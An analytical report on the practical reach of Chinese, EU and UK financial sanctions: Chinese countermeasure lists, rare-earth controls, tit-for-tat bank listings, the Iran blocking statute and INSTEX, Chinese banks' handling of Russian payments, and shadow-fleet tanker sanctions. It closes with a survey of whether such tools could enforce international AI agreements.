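The other legal way out is an OFAC licence, like the one in the Nanjing case. A company can also look for a commercial reason to turn the customer away, since the blocking order forbids it to obey the American sanctions but does not oblige it to accept bad credit or a poor price. Hengli would then have to prove that the company's real motive was to obey the sanctions, so the company has good reason not to put that motive in writing. A company that applies for an exemption, by contrast, tells the ministry exactly which American sanctions it wants to obey.

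## How much financial pressure can China apply in practice?

The penalties in China's sanctions laws matter only to a target with property, customers or suppliers in China, and many of the companies China has listed do little business there.

### How often China uses its lists

WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* gives the number of names China added to its lists each year. The detailed rules for the Export Control List, which covers dual-use goods, took effect only in December 2024.

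| Year | Countermeasure List | Unreliable Entity List | Export Control List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | – | – |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | – |
| 2024 | 113 | 3 | – |
| 2025 | 39 | 76 | 82 |

China made 197 listings across the three lists in 2025, against 116 across two lists in 2024. Its use of the Countermeasure List, the one that can carry an asset freeze, appeared to ease off in 2025, and most of the new listings restrict trade without freezing assets. The number of separate targets is smaller than the number of listings, because China sometimes puts the same company on more than one list.

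Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. China then suspended its measures against five names on the Countermeasure List and its trade and investment bans on 11 American companies on the Unreliable Entity List. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of those bans for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports the same extension for 16 companies on the Export Control List. The United States also extended some of its own suspensions, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

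Companies still face restrictions after a suspension. Chinese firms that want to deal with the 11 companies may apply to the committee that runs the list, which approves those it considers eligible. Exporters of dual-use goods to the 16 still need a licence.

The truce did not stop new listings either. On 5 August 2026 China put seven American companies on the Countermeasure List, according to CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026). One, Compliance Testing, had helped the American telecoms regulator act against Chinese firms. The other six, including Applied DNA Sciences, had helped with American measures against forced labour in Xinjiang.

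### What a listing costs its target

WilmerHale calls the effect of China's countermeasures "largely symbolic". Most of the targets are defence companies, whose work already keeps them out of the Chinese market, and the individuals targeted seldom have assets in China. On 26 December 2025, a week after Washington approved large arms sales to Taiwan, China sanctioned a group of companies and executives, including Palmer Luckey, who called it a "Christmas gift".

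China also tries to protect its own supplies. It has listed the defence subsidiaries of American groups but has generally spared the parent companies, which often sell civilian products that China needs. In December it came close to breaking this habit when it listed "Boeing in St. Louis". Boeing builds most of its military aircraft in that city. China thus avoided naming the whole company, which also sells airliners to Chinese airlines.

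China's June 2026 ban on government purchases from 46 American companies was milder still. Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling lists* points out that most of the 46 were already under Chinese restrictions (Lockheed Martin and Raytheon since 2023) and that the big arms makers sold almost nothing to the Chinese government.

The companies listed in August may have more to lose. A firm that checks where cotton or electronics come from could need samples and records from China, so a ban on dealing with anyone there might damage its business. PVH, which sells clothes in China, was vulnerable for a similar reason. But China wanted the December listings to make arms makers less willing to supply Taiwan, and WilmerHale doubts that this will work on any of them.

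### Why the renminbi gives little power to freeze

A government can freeze only what a target keeps within its reach. Russia lost the use of about €210 billion in the EU because it had chosen to keep its savings there. Few governments keep much in China. By the International Monetary Fund's count, central banks held about 2% of their reserves in renminbi in 2025. A country with $100 billion of reserves and an average mix of currencies would hold:

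- $57 billion in dollars;
- $20 billion in euros;
- $2 billion in renminbi.

A country with $100 billion in reserves and an average share in renminbi would still have $98 billion if China froze that share. Some countries hold far more, and Russia's central bank had about 17% of its reserves in renminbi at the start of 2022. But China is unlikely to want to punish a government that trusts it with that much money.

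China's capital controls help explain why foreigners hold so few renminbi assets. Beijing limits how much money people and companies can take out of the country, so a foreign central bank can't be sure of selling its Chinese bonds and bringing the proceeds home in a crisis. China could lift the controls to make the renminbi more attractive, but its own savers might then move their money abroad. Each time China froze another country's reserves, it would also give other governments a reason to keep theirs elsewhere. This risk may be exaggerated, since the euro's share of reserves has barely changed since the EU froze Russia's money, but the euro was already better established as a reserve currency than the renminbi is.

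Foreign companies with factories in China are the main exception. A German carmaker may have plants, bank accounts and unpaid dividends there, and the authorities could freeze them all in a day. That power comes from the company's investment in China and does not depend on foreign use of the renminbi.

### Payments in renminbi

The renminbi is more important in payments than in reserves, though still far behind the dollar. SWIFT ranked it fifth in August 2026, with 3.26% of payments by value, according to EconoTimes' *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure* (2026). The dollar accounts for about half of payments.

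SWIFT's figures leave out payments that bypass its network. Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, estimates that the renminbi's share of global payments is 6% to 7%, which ranks it third (Ding, 2026, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*). His estimate adds transfers inside banks and payments through CIPS, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System that China opened in 2015. Including these payments is reasonable, though Pan has an interest in a high number, and even 7% would only match sterling's share on SWIFT.

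Unlike SWIFT, CIPS clears and settles payments. If the Brazilian factory paid for its copper in renminbi, its bank would probably send the payment through a member of CIPS, and Beijing could order that member to refuse it. The United States has the same kind of power over dollar clearing, but on a much larger scale. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, or a little under $100 billion per working day. CHIPS, the largest private clearing system for dollars, handles around $1.8 trillion a day.

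If China refused a customer's payments, the customer could normally ask to pay in dollars or euros instead. Russian and Iranian traders whom the West has already cut off do not have that option, so China's power to refuse payments is probably greatest over its own partners. CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, is more useful to China for protection against other countries' sanctions than for imposing sanctions itself.

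This may change, but slowly. Hoffman's *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar* (2026) cites Atlantic Council data showing that the dollar still dominates trade and foreign exchange while the renminbi gains ground. The renminbi's share of SWIFT payments rose from 2.8% in July 2025 to 3.1% a year later, according to Sputnik's *人民幣支付在SWIFT系統中的份額連續兩個月保持穩定* (2026). At that pace, it would take about 13 years to reach sterling's present share.

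### Loans and access to the Chinese market

Lending gives Beijing more financial power over poorer governments. AidData, an American research lab, counted $1.34 trillion in Chinese loans and grants to developing countries between 2000 and 2021. Much of it came from two state banks, China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China. A state bank can put pressure on a borrower without a sanctions law by withholding the next instalment of a loan, refusing to postpone a repayment or declaring a default.

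Some loan contracts make it easier for China to apply financial pressure. *How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 governments and found that China Development Bank treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default. Many contracts also had cross-default clauses, which let a lender act on one loan because of trouble with another. In 2016, a new government in Argentina wanted to reconsider two dams that Chinese banks were financing. Under such a clause, cancelling the dams could also have stopped Chinese funding for a railway, and Argentina kept the project in a smaller form.

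This kind of pressure works best on a government that can't borrow elsewhere. China can lose money too, because its state bank takes the loss if the borrower defaults. The pressure doesn't work on a rich country or a company that owes China nothing.

Access to the Chinese market gives Beijing power over richer targets. Lotte lost most of its Chinese shops without any formal sanction. China put similar pressure on Lithuania after it let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius in 2021. China downgraded relations, as the South China Morning Post recounts, and its customs officers stopped clearing many Lithuanian goods. By the EU's figures, Lithuanian exports to China fell by 80% in the first ten months of 2022. The direct damage was small, because China had been buying only about 1% of Lithuania's exports. Beijing had more effect by pressing German manufacturers, which sell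 a great deal in China, to stop using Lithuanian parts.

### Rare earths are a stronger lever

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China does 91% of the world's rare earth processing, according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026). A factory that has never held renminbi or borrowed from a Chinese bank may still be unable to operate without rare earths.

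In April 2025 China began to require a licence for exports of seven rare earths. Within weeks carmakers were running short of magnets, and in May Ford closed a plant in Chicago for about a week. In October China widened the controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China added five elements and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

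China suspended the October rules on rare earths as part of the truce with the United States, which in return suspended a plan to extend its own export controls to the affiliates of listed companies. The deal also covered tariffs and port fees, so the US concession can't be attributed to rare earths alone. But the concession mattered to the United States, and it is hard to find a Chinese asset freeze that achieved as much.

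Beijing has kept most of this bargaining power. The suspension now runs only until 10 January 2027, and the April licensing rules have remained in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

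Export controls lose force as buyers find other suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth sales to Japan in 2010, Japan cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade. The US government is now backing two companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, that are trying to build an American supply chain. China put both on its Export Control List in June 2026. The listing may slow them down, but it also gives their customers another reason to want a supplier outside China.

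### Two Chinese banks and two Lithuanian ones

China's dispute with the EU over banks is the clearest case of the other side withdrawing a sanction after China used a financial countermeasure. On 18 July 2025 the EU agreed to ban transactions with Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Heilongjiang Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank, two small lenders from cities near the Russian border. They were the first Chinese banks on an EU sanctions list, according to Bermingham's *European Union sanctions 2 Chinese banks over aid to Russia*. The EU alleged that the two banks had provided crypto services to Russia, according to WorldECR's *China sanctions Lithuanian banks in retaliation for 18th Sanctions Package measures* (2025).

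Beijing had tried to prevent the listing. The Ukrainian news site Babel reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned Kaja Kallas "three or four times" of a backlash when they met in early July. The warnings may have led to a concession. On the day of the decision, the Commission told member states' ambassadors that it would review the listings after six months, and that the banks could come off the list if they proved they had stopped supporting the Russian military.

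The EU ban on two small Chinese banks took effect on 9 August. Within a week, MOFCOM put two small Lithuanian banks, Urbo Bankas and Mano Bankas, on the Countermeasure List and forbade people and organisations in China to deal with them. China was already in a dispute with Lithuania when it chose these banks.

At least one of the banks, Urbo Bankas (2026), said the ban had no material impact because transfers to customers of Chinese financial institutions had always been an insignificant share of its business.

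On 23 April 2026 the EU removed both Chinese banks from its list. China lifted its countermeasures against both Lithuanian banks the next day, citing the EU's decision, according to Xinhua's *China lifts countermeasures against two EU financial institutions* (2026).

### Did the retaliation work?

The EU's explanation does not mention retaliation. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) states that five institutions, including the two Chinese banks, had closed loopholes and ended the activities for which the EU had listed them. The European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) says only that the five had committed not to engage in those activities. In its *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, the Commission credits talks with the countries concerned and presents the removals as proof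 that sanctions can change behaviour.

The Chinese legal commentary *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (CTILS, 2026) draws the opposite lesson, treating the case as a successful precedent that shows reciprocal countermeasures can make the other side reconsider.

The EU's account fits more of the facts. The other institutions it removed that day were in Tajikistan, according to Mayer Brown's *EU Adopts 20th Package Against Russia & Parallel Sanctions on Belarus* (2026), and Tajikistan has far less leverage over Europe. In July the EU also released a bank in Azerbaijan after deciding that the bank had dealt with the original problem. The Commission had promised the review before China acted against the Lithuanian banks. If the countermeasure cost those banks as little as Urbo Bankas says, the EU had little reason to give in.

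The Chinese reading still has some basis. Removing a bank takes a unanimous vote, so Lithuania had to agree, and it could expect its own banks to benefit. The EU may also have worried about what China would do next, since Beijing could do far more than ban Urbo Bankas. Wang's warnings in early July, before the EU had listed anyone, may have achieved more than the countermeasure in August. Records of the two Chinese banks' Russian business would help settle the matter. The EU's explanation would be convincing if the banks had stopped serving sanctioned customers well before April 2026, but politics would seem to have played a larger part if they had only signed a promise.

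Whatever the reason, the EU was still willing to list other Chinese companies. On the day it released the banks, it imposed new restrictions on several Chinese firms for supplying Russia's arms industry. The next day, China freed the EU's banks but replied to the restrictions by adding seven European entities, including the Belgian gunmaker FN Herstal, to its Export Control List, citing arms sales to Taiwan.

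The foreign banks that the EU added to its sanctions in April were in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia*, those it added in July were a Mongolian bank, a Kyrgyz bank and two Indian branches of Russian banks. Neither round included a Chinese bank, which could mean that China had deterred the EU or that Chinese banks had become more careful.

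### Fourteen for fourteen

On 23 July 2026 the EU tightened export restrictions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong that it accused of supporting Russia's war effort. The next day China added 14 European entities to its Export Control List. This time China's commerce ministry said openly that it was responding to the EU's sanctions. *China hits Europe's defence industry* (Uznańska, 2026) calls the speed and intensity of the response unprecedented.

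China changed how it retaliated as well as how quickly. In 2025 it responded to the EU by banning dealings with two banks, but this had little effect on the banks. In July 2026 it cut off the supply of dual-use goods, including rare earths and permanent magnets, to organisations that might depend on them. The targets included the German arms maker Rheinmetall, the Czech company Tatra Trucks and Wrocław University of Science and Technology. Uznańska thinks China chose them for their importance to Europe's defence supply chains, and that it also wanted to weaken support for new EU measures against Chinese industrial competition.

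One target was the Lithuanian laser maker Ekspla, according to *China adds Lithuanian firm to export control list in possible retaliation* (Deveikis, 2026). Ekspla can't lawfully get round the ban by ordering Chinese dual-use components through a German distributor, because China also forbids foreigners to pass them on. Squire Patton Boggs cautions that nobody yet knows how China will enforce that rule outside its borders. A distributor that breaks it has little to fear unless it relies on Chinese suppliers, in which case it would be risking its own business.

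The ban covers only dual-use goods, so a listed company can still buy ordinary Chinese products and be paid by Chinese customers. The ban could still seriously harm a manufacturer that needs a particular magnet. Uznańska reports that since 2025 China had been refusing rare-earth licences when the final buyer was a defence company, so some of the 14 listed companies may have lost those supplies before July.

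On 26 November the EU removed a Chinese company, Yusha Group, from its export-control list. China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision and said it hoped for more, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026). In the same reply, the ministry said that European companies had applied to leave China's own list and that it was reviewing the applications.

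## What can these powers do if the United States stays out or objects?

The United States took no part when the EU and China penalised each other's companies in July 2026. It still matters to both, because their large banks hold dollar accounts in New York and could do little international business without them. How much the EU, the UK or China can achieve with a sanction therefore depends partly on whether the United States supports it, ignores it or objects.

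Suppose the EU and the UK have both sanctioned Marr, and the freeze extends to Kestrel Metals. A bank that needs dollars is then in one of these positions:

| Bank | US sanctions Kestrel too | US does nothing | US objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt or London | Must refuse Kestrel under local law, and would risk its dollar account by serving it | Must refuse Kestrel under local law, with no dollars at stake | Must refuse Kestrel under local law, and might risk its dollar account by doing so |
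| Shanghai | Has no duty to refuse under European law, but often does so to protect its dollar account | Can serve Kestrel, even in dollars, and risks only its business in euros and pounds | Can serve Kestrel, and has Washington on its side |

The United States has rarely punished banks for carrying out an ally's sanctions, so there are few cases on which to base the last column. It has more often clashed with Europe by sanctioning a country that Europeans wanted to trade with, and the best-documented case is Iran.

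### The EU's blocking statute

In May 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for trade. It then restored its secondary sanctions, which threatened European companies that did business with Iran. European governments wanted to save the deal, so they needed to maintain some trade with Iran.

The EU's first tool was its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation responding to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. In August 2018 the EU added the restored American sanctions on Iran to the foreign laws the statute covers. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with those laws, makes foreign judgments based on them unenforceable in the EU, and lets companies sue for losses the laws cause. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would cause it serious damage. Member states set the penalties,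 and Germany's maximum fine is €500,000.

A lawsuit by Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, tested the ban. The bank bought its telephone and internet services from a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, a group that earned about half its revenue in the United States. The subsidiary ended the contracts less than two weeks after the American sanctions returned in November 2018, according to the law firm Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021). A Hamburg court hearing the case asked the EU's highest court how to apply the statute.

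The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) settled several points:

- The ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything.
- A customer can rely on the ban in a civil lawsuit.
- A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another motive.
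- A national court can treat the termination as void, but not if this would cause the company disproportionate economic loss. It matters whether the company first asked the Commission for permission.

Steptoe's *First Court of Justice judgment to interpret EU Blocking Statute* notes that the judges avoided some of the more far-reaching views in an earlier advisory opinion. The exception for disproportionate loss greatly limits the statute. The more a company sells in the United States, the more it stands to lose by defying US sanctions, and the stronger its defence for complying with them. The statute therefore most constrains companies with little American business, which had the least reason to leave Iran in the first place.

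### Why European companies left Iran

When the United States announced the return of its sanctions, the French oil company Total had spent less than €40 million on an Iranian gas field. It had over $10 billion invested in the United States, and American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, so it pulled out of the Iranian project. Any fine that a European government was likely to impose for leaving would have been too small to outweigh what Total risked losing in the United States.

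Smaller exporters with no American business still needed a bank to receive their money, and that bank usually had a correspondent in New York. A government can forbid a bank to obey American sanctions, but forcing one to open an account for a risky customer is much harder because, as in China, the bank can give a commercial reason for refusing.

### INSTEX and its single transaction

In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom founded INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without moving money between Europe and Iran. If a French firm sold medicine to Iran for €1 million and an Italian firm bought Iranian pistachios for the same amount, the Italian importer would pay the French exporter, and in Iran the buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio grower.

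Seven more European countries became shareholders in INSTEX. In early 2020 the company completed an export of medical goods, and the German Federal Foreign Office promised in *INSTEX successfully concludes first transaction* that more would follow. AP's *Europe dissolves Iran trade system that never took off* (2023) reports that this was the only transaction. The board decided to liquidate the company in January 2023, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, and the governments announced the closure that March.

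In a joint statement published by the UK government, INSTEX's three founders said that European exporters had wanted to use it but that Iran had systematically blocked it for political reasons. An Iranian spokesman replied that Europe was covering up its failure to become financially independent of the United States, according to Financial Tribune's *Europe's Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*.

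Both explanations are partly true. Iran could have approved more transactions. But it had signed the nuclear deal to sell oil and regain access to foreign banks, and a channel mainly for humanitarian goods gave it neither. The scheme also required Europeans to buy roughly as much from Iran as they sold to it. Once European refineries had stopped buying Iranian oil, Europe imported little from Iran that could offset its exports.

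Europe's failure over Iran is weaker evidence about its power to impose its own sanctions. INSTEX and the blocking statute needed companies to take a large risk for a small market, while a sanction only requires a bank to turn a customer away. To stop a European sanction, Washington would have to penalise European banks for refusing a customer, which would disrupt banks that American companies use every day. It could do this, but it would harm the United States much more than keeping Total out of Iran did.

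### Chinese banks and the threat over Russia

China's largest banks have also given in to American pressure, even though their government rejects it. The four biggest complied with earlier US sanctions on Iran and North Korea to keep their access to dollar clearing, according to RBC-Ukraine's *China banks tighten restrictions on Russia*.

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that exposed foreign banks to secondary sanctions for handling certain payments connected with Russia's war industry. Gibson Dunn's *OFAC Creates New Russia-Related Secondary Sanctions Risks for Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024) stresses that a bank could be sanctioned even if it handled such a payment unknowingly. That made it dangerous for banks to rely on a customer's word about a shipment's contents.

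Banks reacted within weeks. Ukrinform's *Chinese banks tighten restrictions on Russia after Biden's sanctions order* quotes Bloomberg's sources as saying that Chinese banks would stop serving Russia's military industry, whatever the currency or place of the transaction. The banks would also check whether their customers had Russian owners, and look at non-Russian firms that sent important goods to Russia through third countries. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of recent US secondary sanctions authority targeting foreign financial institutions* cites reports that banks in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia also delayed or refused Russian payments. The banks reacted before Washington had carried out its threat, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks curb Russia transactions with eye on global financial markets*.

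The problem persisted more than two years later. China and Russia now settle most of their trade in their own currencies, but *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* (Ma, 2026) quotes a deputy head of Sberbank complaining of constant gaps in the payment system. Payments must pass through extra intermediary banks, which often reject them without a detailed explanation.

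The payment data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. About a third of Russia's foreign trade was in yuan by December 2023, according to the journalist Ben Aris. Bankingnews' *Αμερικανικό μπλόκο στο γιουάν* (2026), a Greek report from November, puts the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports at 22%, with the rouble now dominant in trade with Asia. The first figure covers all trade and the second only exports, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Russian exporters may also prefer roubles for their own reasons. But if Chinese banks were handling Russian business freely, it would be odd for the yuan's share to be falling.

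### The small banks that took over

Russian importers moved to smaller banks that had less to lose. One was Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank in eastern China, which became their main channel after the invasion of Ukraine. In early 2024 it told clients it was ending relations with all Russian and Belarusian organisations, according to The Moscow Times' *Major Chinese Bank Halts All Settlements With Russia* (2024), citing the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

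The bank was in the news again in November 2026. Il Giornale's *La banca cinese e i soldi di Russia e Iran* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found the bank had been a key channel for Russian and Iranian money, some of which paid for goods with possible military uses. Shell companies and intermediaries hid the real customers, and the documents do not establish that the bank's managers knew who they were. The bank says it obeys the law and has begun an internal inquiry. Even if a bank closes every account in a Russian name, it can still receive Russian money through a trading company in a third country.

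American officials had flagged the bank under both Biden and Trump, but Washington never sanctioned it. It was hard to prove what the bank knew, and officials worried about relations with Beijing and the stability of China's financial system. Some former officials think China deliberately leaves risky customers to small banks so that any American penalty will fall on a bank whose loss would do China little harm.

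Cutting the largest Chinese banks off from dollars would also be risky for the United States. Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?* explains that American companies might be unable to pay Chinese factories, which would disrupt supplies of goods from electronics to medicines. Washington has still continued to issue warnings. Flatley's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Secondary Sanctions Risk* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that year that the Treasury had warned two Chinese banks about Iranian business. China's first blocking order, issued in May 2026, protected refineries but did nothing to replace the dollars a bank would lose.

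Heihe Rural Commercial Bank, one of the two small lenders that the EU listed in July 2025, was among the last Chinese banks still taking payments from unsanctioned Russian banks. It stopped in late August, about two weeks after the EU's ban took effect, according to Zadorozhnyy's *Key Chinese bank reportedly halts Russia payments after EU sanctions*. The bank told importers it was "adjusting infrastructure". The timing suggests that an EU listing can deter a small Chinese bank, perhaps because larger banks then avoid it. It also supports the EU's explanation for delisting the bank in April 2026, since the payments had reportedly ended eight months earlier. The evidence is thin, though, because the report rests on what importers told Vedomosti.

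Some of the money no longer passes through banks. In *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow*, Rowley and Baghdasaryan (2026) trace it to the Sadovod market, a 160-acre site of clothing and appliance stalls, where informal dealers turn cash into payments to China. They also describe the role of A7, a Russian payments firm. Such channels are probably slower and more expensive than a bank transfer, but neither OFAC nor a European authority can easily monitor them.

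### Europe against the shadow fleet, without Washington

Tanker sanctions are the best test of what Europe can do alone. The United States sanctioned 182 Russian-controlled ships on 10 January 2025, ten days before Biden left office, and then stopped, while the EU and the UK kept sanctioning more. According to Brookings' *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia*, the EU also adopted a sharply lower price cap on Russian crude in July 2025, and the United States did not join it.

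Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions* gives the totals for August 2026:

| Tankers sanctioned by | Number |
|---|---|
| United States | 216 |
| United Kingdom | 627 |
| European Union | 671 |
| All three | 178 |
| At least one of them | 740 |

*Assessing the impact of sanctions on Russia's shadow fleet* (2025), by the cargo-tracking firm Kpler, compared how much oil each tanker carried, and how far, before and after it was sanctioned. This combined measure fell by 70% on average for ships on the American list and by 30% for ships that only the EU or the UK had listed. Indian refineries took 0.5% of their crude from tankers on the American list but 18% from tankers on the EU or UK lists.

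The comparison is imperfect because the American list concentrated on ships sailing from Russia's Pacific ports, mostly to China, and ships on other routes might have reacted differently to the same sanction. But the gap is large, and Kpler offers a plausible explanation that buyers and their banks are more reluctant to defy Washington because they need dollars.

Europe has partly made up for its weaker effect by listing more ships. If Kpler's averages still held in 2026, and the ships were of similar size, the lost capacity would be roughly:

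- American list: 216 × 70% ≈ 151 ships
- European lists only: 524 × 30% ≈ 157 ships

Europe may have removed about as much tanker capacity as the United States, but it needed more than twice as many listings to do it. European sanctions made the trade more awkward and probably more expensive, but Russia kept exporting oil by bringing in other tankers. Its crude exports reached 3.7 million barrels a day in September 2025, a seasonal high, partly because Ukrainian drones had damaged refineries that would otherwise have used the oil.

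American sanctions can weaken too. Shipments on tankers under US sanctions fell from 35 million barrels a month in 2023 and 2024 to 7 million in 2025, but then picked up, most visibly in July 2026. Brookings blames the Trump administration for not punishing those who deal with the ships. The war with Iran had also made oil scarce, which gave buyers another reason to take the risk. The high volumes in July may not last.

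The United States has since moved further from Europe. A law that Trump signed in September 2026 would have put tariffs of up to 100% on the five largest importers of Russian crude oil or gas. He waived its main measures in October, before they took effect (Singh and Ward, *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*, 2026). He had waived sanctions on Russian diesel weeks earlier (Mueller, *US sanction waivers are Russian economic boon*, 2026).

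The EU kept pursuing sanctions against Russia. In November the Commission proposed new measures against Russian banks, crypto services, tankers and refineries, according to Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package* (2026). But disagreements between European governments limit what the EU does. In *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions*, Jozwiak describes how governments that could no longer blame Orbán stripped back the July 2026 package in arguments over Russian fish, travel visas and the oil price cap.

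### Do more countries make a sanction stronger?

A second country's refusal to sell can do more damage than the first's, because a target can often replace one supplier with another. If only the United States refuses to sell a machine, the target may be able to buy a German one for slightly more. If Germany refuses as well, the target may have to settle for a worse machine at a much higher price.

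*Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of world trade to estimate how the losses from sanctions change depending on which countries take part. It examines the 2012 sanctions on Iran and the 2014 sanctions on Russia, and estimates the losses for both the target and the countries imposing the sanctions. It also estimates the most damage that sanctions could do, first by extending the measures to a complete trade embargo and then by adding every other country in the world.

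*The value of coalitions*, published in *Economic Policy*, found that sanctions by a coalition cost the target more than sanctions by one country alone and reduce the burden on each member. Hinz said in a press release that the target's losses are significant even if some major economies stay out. The paper adds that large developing economies such as China could make a coalition considerably more powerful.

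This is good evidence that Europe and Britain gain by acting together and that China's participation would be valuable. But the model measures economic damage and cannot predict whether a government will give in. The 2014 sanctions hurt Russia, and it still invaded Ukraine in 2022. A trade model also can't account for the fear of losing dollar accounts, which probably explains much of the difference in Kpler's figures. For a financial sanction, US participation may matter more than whether the coalition has five members or fifteen.

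Members also need a reason to stay. According to the press release, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Australia bear the lowest costs in absolute terms, and Hinz suggests that countries with low costs could compensate those with high ones. A member that expects to pay for everyone may refuse, as Belgium did over the legal risk of the reparations loan.

### Are other currencies weakening the dollar's hold?

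Some changes support the view that American financial power is fading. Russia and China have largely stopped using dollars in trade with each other, and China has its own clearing system. Each American sanction also gives its targets another reason to look for ways to avoid paying through New York banks.

A bank that switches to yuan is still exposed to secondary sanctions because it can lose its dollar account. It is safe only if it can do without dollars altogether, and few large banks can. The yuan's share of world payments is growing too slowly to change that soon.

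To evade sanctions, however, a country needs only a few banks, brokers or cash dealers that can operate without the dollar, and Russia has repeatedly found some. Evasion can therefore become easier while overall currency shares stay almost unchanged. Each of these channels tends to close once it becomes well known, as the reports about Chouzhou and Heihe suggest, so they work better for some payments than for a country's entire trade.

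The recent recovery in shipments on tankers sanctioned by the United States seems to reflect a change in the price of oil and, if Brookings is right, buyers' weaker belief that Washington would punish them. The euro and the renminbi seem to have had little to do with it, since the buyers needed dollars as much in July 2026 as they had in 2025. A president could restore the belief in punishment with a few penalties, long before any other currency could replace the dollar.

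## Which of them could use finance against a state or company that breaks an AI agreement?

So far, governments have used their financial powers in cases involving wars, oil, weapons and trade disputes. None has used them to enforce an AI agreement, and as of early December 2026, no AI agreement in force provided for sanctions.

### What exists in late 2026

The nearest thing to a binding AI treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention requires members to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but not China. The convention takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three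 Council of Europe member states. Only the EU, which is not a member state, has ratified it, in May 2026. The convention's text provides for a follow-up mechanism and cooperation between the parties, but not for financial penalties (Council of Europe, 2024).

Two political pacts from the autumn of 2026 are even weaker. In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House that calls for strong internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it includes no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

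On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Britain, France and Japan took part, but the United States and China did not. Developers promise in the declaration to be able to shut down their models, even during training, but it sets no penalty for breaking that promise. On serious incidents, the signatories recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

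The EU has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The US government opposed international rules at the time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Any such pact is still some way off.

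### What the proposals say about penalties

So far, researchers rather than governments have written such treaties. The most detailed is a full draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run, the computation that produces a model, of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval for runs above 10²². An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

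Two clauses mention sanctions:

- Article XI(3)(c) lets the Executive Council "call for sanctions" when it finds a violation.
- Article XII(2) names economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as steps that should normally come before "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

The EU, the UK and China would each have to turn a call for sanctions into an order to their own banks, because the call itself doesn't freeze any assets. The draft takes this approach from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can also only recommend such measures. The draft doesn't say whose assets to freeze or what the target must do to get them back, and it lets states skip the financial stage in an emergency. Given how fast its authors think AI could develop, a government might well call any serious breach an emergency.

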